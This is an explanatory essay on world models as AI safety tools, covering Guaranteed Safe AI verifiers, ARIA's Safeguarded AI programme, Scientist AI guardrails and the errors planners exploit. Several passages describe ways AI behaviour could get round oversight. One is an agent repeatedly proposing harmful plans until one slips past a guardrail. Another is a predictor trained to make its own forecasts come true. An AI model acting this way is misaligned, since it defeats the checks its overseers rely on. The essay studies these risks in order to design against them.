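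A world model can predict well and still be unsafe to plan with. In *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), Yu surveys 163 works and concludes that errors in a model's observations, memory or predictions can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model is updated. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for a compromise in which a network learns the predictions and the agent builds a symbolic summary of them that a program can check. It cites methods that measure how far such a summary departs from the environment, but it is a position paper and does not demonstrate the approach.

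### Guaranteed Safe AI

An explicit world model can also be used to check an agent that nobody can read. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of systems with three components:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world, including the uncertainty about this.
- **Safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
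- **Verifier:** a program that proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

For example, a company could require that the pump agent never order a repair with less than a 25% chance of restoring the flow. If restoring the flow is worth 1,000, the agent replaces the filter whenever the flow is low. This repair has a 29% chance of working when there is vibration and a 78% chance when there isn't. The agent orders nothing when the flow is normal. A verifier can prove that the agent meets the requirement by checking all four combinations of flow and vibration readings.

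The proof applies only to the model. If the pumps also have closed valves, the chance of a cure with vibration is 22%, so the agent breaks the rule even though the proof is correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. Level 1 is a neural simulator that nobody can read. Level 2 is a learned generator of causal models, which developers test by checking whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the causal models, as engineers could do for the pump. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no world model, because the proof covers every possible world.

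The proposal places no restrictions on how the AI works, so people could predict that its effects would stay within certain limits without being able to predict its actions. Engineers already use handwritten models and proofs for aircraft controllers and other systems in known environments, but extending this to general-purpose AI is still only a proposal.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on the idea in its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally led. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI* that the original thesis, in early 2024, was that frontier AI could be economically useful in safety-critical domains. Technical Area 1 of the programme builds tools, which ARIA planned would include AI assistants that help people write and review world models and specifications. Technical Area 2 was to develop the machine learning for a general-purpose version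 of the whole process.

ARIA has since cancelled Technical Area 2. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said he would probably have selected none of the teams applying for its second phase. He expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary capabilities soon anyway, which made a dedicated team less valuable. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now describes a broader set of mathematical tools for assurance, to be applied first to cybersecurity. Ammann directs the programme and Dalrymple is its technical adviser.

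Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because software's behaviour follows from its code much more closely than a city's follows from any model. But success there would be only weak evidence that the same method could work for an AI that gives medical advice or manages a company.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that predicts the effects of actions but has no goals of its own. It has two parts. A world model generates theories, including causal ones, that could explain the data. A separate inference machine answers questions by averaging over these theories, giving more weight to the more probable ones.

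Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for another AI. Before the other AI acts, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause a specified harm, and the system blocks the action if that probability is too high. People could also ask which theories led to the estimate. The inference machine would itself be a neural network trained to approximate the correct probabilities, so it would perform amortised inference on a very large scale.

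*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more detailed version. Its central component, the Predictor, is a neural network that gives the probability that a statement is true. Before training, a process called contextualisation divides the data into facts and things people have said. For example, a thermometer reading goes in as a fact, but a claim that temperatures will rise by a certain amount is recorded only as something somebody claimed, and the Predictor has to estimate whether it is true. This is meant to stop the Predictor from imitating people or agreeing with them.

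A training rule is also meant to keep the Predictor from acquiring goals. Under this rule, nothing in training may depend on what happens after someone uses a prediction. *The Case for Scientist AI*, by LawZero, which is developing the system, illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then plays badly to make it true. If training rewarded the Predictor for forecasts that came true after their release, the Predictor could likewise learn to make its forecasts come true. Training on a fixed set of past data doesn't give it that incentive.

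Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that is dangerous despite its guardrail. A dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such Predictors are extremely rare among all possible ones, and that nothing in training specifically favours them. The theorem doesn't cover misuse by people or errors caused by too little data or computation.

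Most of this system has not been built. The 2026 paper lists the requirements for contextualisation but gives no complete algorithm for it. LawZero acknowledges that the assumptions would benefit from empirical testing. Its *Research* page lists two papers on the design and an experiment on whether existing language models can detect disturbances in their own activity, but none of these tests a trained Predictor.

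### Whether the world is too large to model

A world model for the pump has four variables, but a guardrail for a general-purpose AI might have to predict the effects of a letter, a share purchase or a new medicine. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, points out that many of these effects depend on people, and concludes that the world model must cover the social world as well as the physical one. He also concludes that engineers must write the model as ordinary or symbolic software so that they can prove things about it. His claim that nobody can prove any general property of a neural network is too strong, since some image classifiers have certified robustness.

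One reply from Dalrymple and colleagues is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee can be weak. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 1,000 steps, it is only 37%.

They suggest modelling people by listing their possible behaviours without probabilities, and proving that the plan is safe under every one. But a long list can rule out almost every plan. If the pump model included the possibility that a technician fits the filter incorrectly, with no probability attached, no repair would have a guaranteed chance of success.

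They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would itself need to predict well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That is plausible, but people might still be unable to read or audit such a model. Their most convincing reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and an explicit model at least makes them visible. An engineer who knows about the valve can notice that the pump model has no variable for it.

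### Planners that find the model's errors

A planner picks the action with the best predicted result, and a prediction may look good because the model overestimates that action. Suppose 20 possible repairs are each worth 100, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 50. The estimates are correct on average, but the agent picks the repair with the highest estimate, and that estimate will average about 193. The more options the agent considers, the more it will overestimate its choice.

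*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows a related problem with world models written as code, which can pass a test and still make an agent play worse. Aguilar Martín added a rule to a small board game that decides some games by the pieces left when time runs out. The rule decides 2.5% of games between random players but about half of the games between competent ones. A model without the rule passed a test on random games and was more than 98% accurate on the positions the planner visited. An agent planning with that model won only 40.4% of its games against an opponent with the true rules, compared with 49.5% when both sides had the true rules. The main measurement, over 4,800 games, used a hand-built agent that played like the language model's incomplete program. A separate test with programs written by the language model confirmed the effect.

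If a rule affects a share r of random games, the expected harm from testing on N of them is

danger = loss from the missing rule × (1 − r)^N

With r at 2.5%, a test of 20 games misses the rule 60% of the time. It takes 119 games to get this below 5%. The formula gives only the chance that the test misses the rule. The language model might still fail to learn a rule that appears in the examples. In Aguilar Martín's experiments, the language model correctly wrote the rules described to it but never inferred the missing one from examples, however many it received.

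The obvious remedy is to test the model where the planner will use it. In another small game, with hidden information, Aguilar Martín wrote a faulty function for inferring the hidden state. The function passed all 8,156 checks on random games, but the planner lost every game it played with it. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a trusted expert program exposed the error. But the expert program already had the true rules, and nobody has such a program for the economy or a hospital. An automatic search also found the error after examining only 17 positions, though in larger games it could take too long to be practical.

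Scientist AI avoids part of this problem because it doesn't choose actions. As a guardrail, however, it would check the plans of an agent that does. Suppose the guardrail misses one harmful plan in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent. An agent that keeps proposing new harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it in 1,000 attempts. The safety theorem doesn't cover such accidental, uncoordinated mistakes. Limiting the number of attempts and alerting a person after the first refusal would help more than a small improvement in accuracy.

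### Opaque inference and readable mistakes

Scientist AI also relies on a neural network, the component that an explicit model was supposed to replace. Bengio and colleagues argue that the training objective has only one best solution, the correct probabilities, so more computation should bring the network closer to it. But this argument is about the limit of increasing computation, and a user who receives a probability of 2% can't tell how far that answer is from the correct one.

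As a partial remedy, the 2026 design includes a second network, the Explainer, which can propose intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor averages its answer over them. Because these statements are part of the computation, they are better evidence of how the system reached its answer than a summary written afterwards. But a network still supplies the probability of each statement. Unlike the pump program, the Predictor has no explicit model that can correct a network's guess, so developers would have to test its probabilities for consistency with each other and against known outcomes.

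Even with exact inference, a clear specification can be wrong. The pump agent's specification counts only the value of restoring the flow, but a worn bearing left in place may later damage the pump. If this damage would cost more than about 88 on average, replacing the bearing is the better choice. The agent will predictably replace the filter anyway, because its specification omits the damage. A mechanic who reads the specification can at least point out the omission.

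Gaps in a definition of harm to people are much harder to notice. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague and suggest using narrower substitutes, or several specifications at once. Bengio and colleagues (2025) go further and doubt that anyone can formally state the difference between right and wrong without listing every case.

The Predictor's guardrail shows how a precise rule can go wrong. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount, which we can measure in decibans, as with weight of evidence. An answer that raises the risk from one in a billion to one in a million adds 30 decibans, while one that raises it from 30% to 50% adds only 3.7. With a threshold of 10 decibans, the guardrail would withhold the first answer and release the second. The designers could prevent this by also limiting the total probability of harm, but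 they would have to think of adding that limit.
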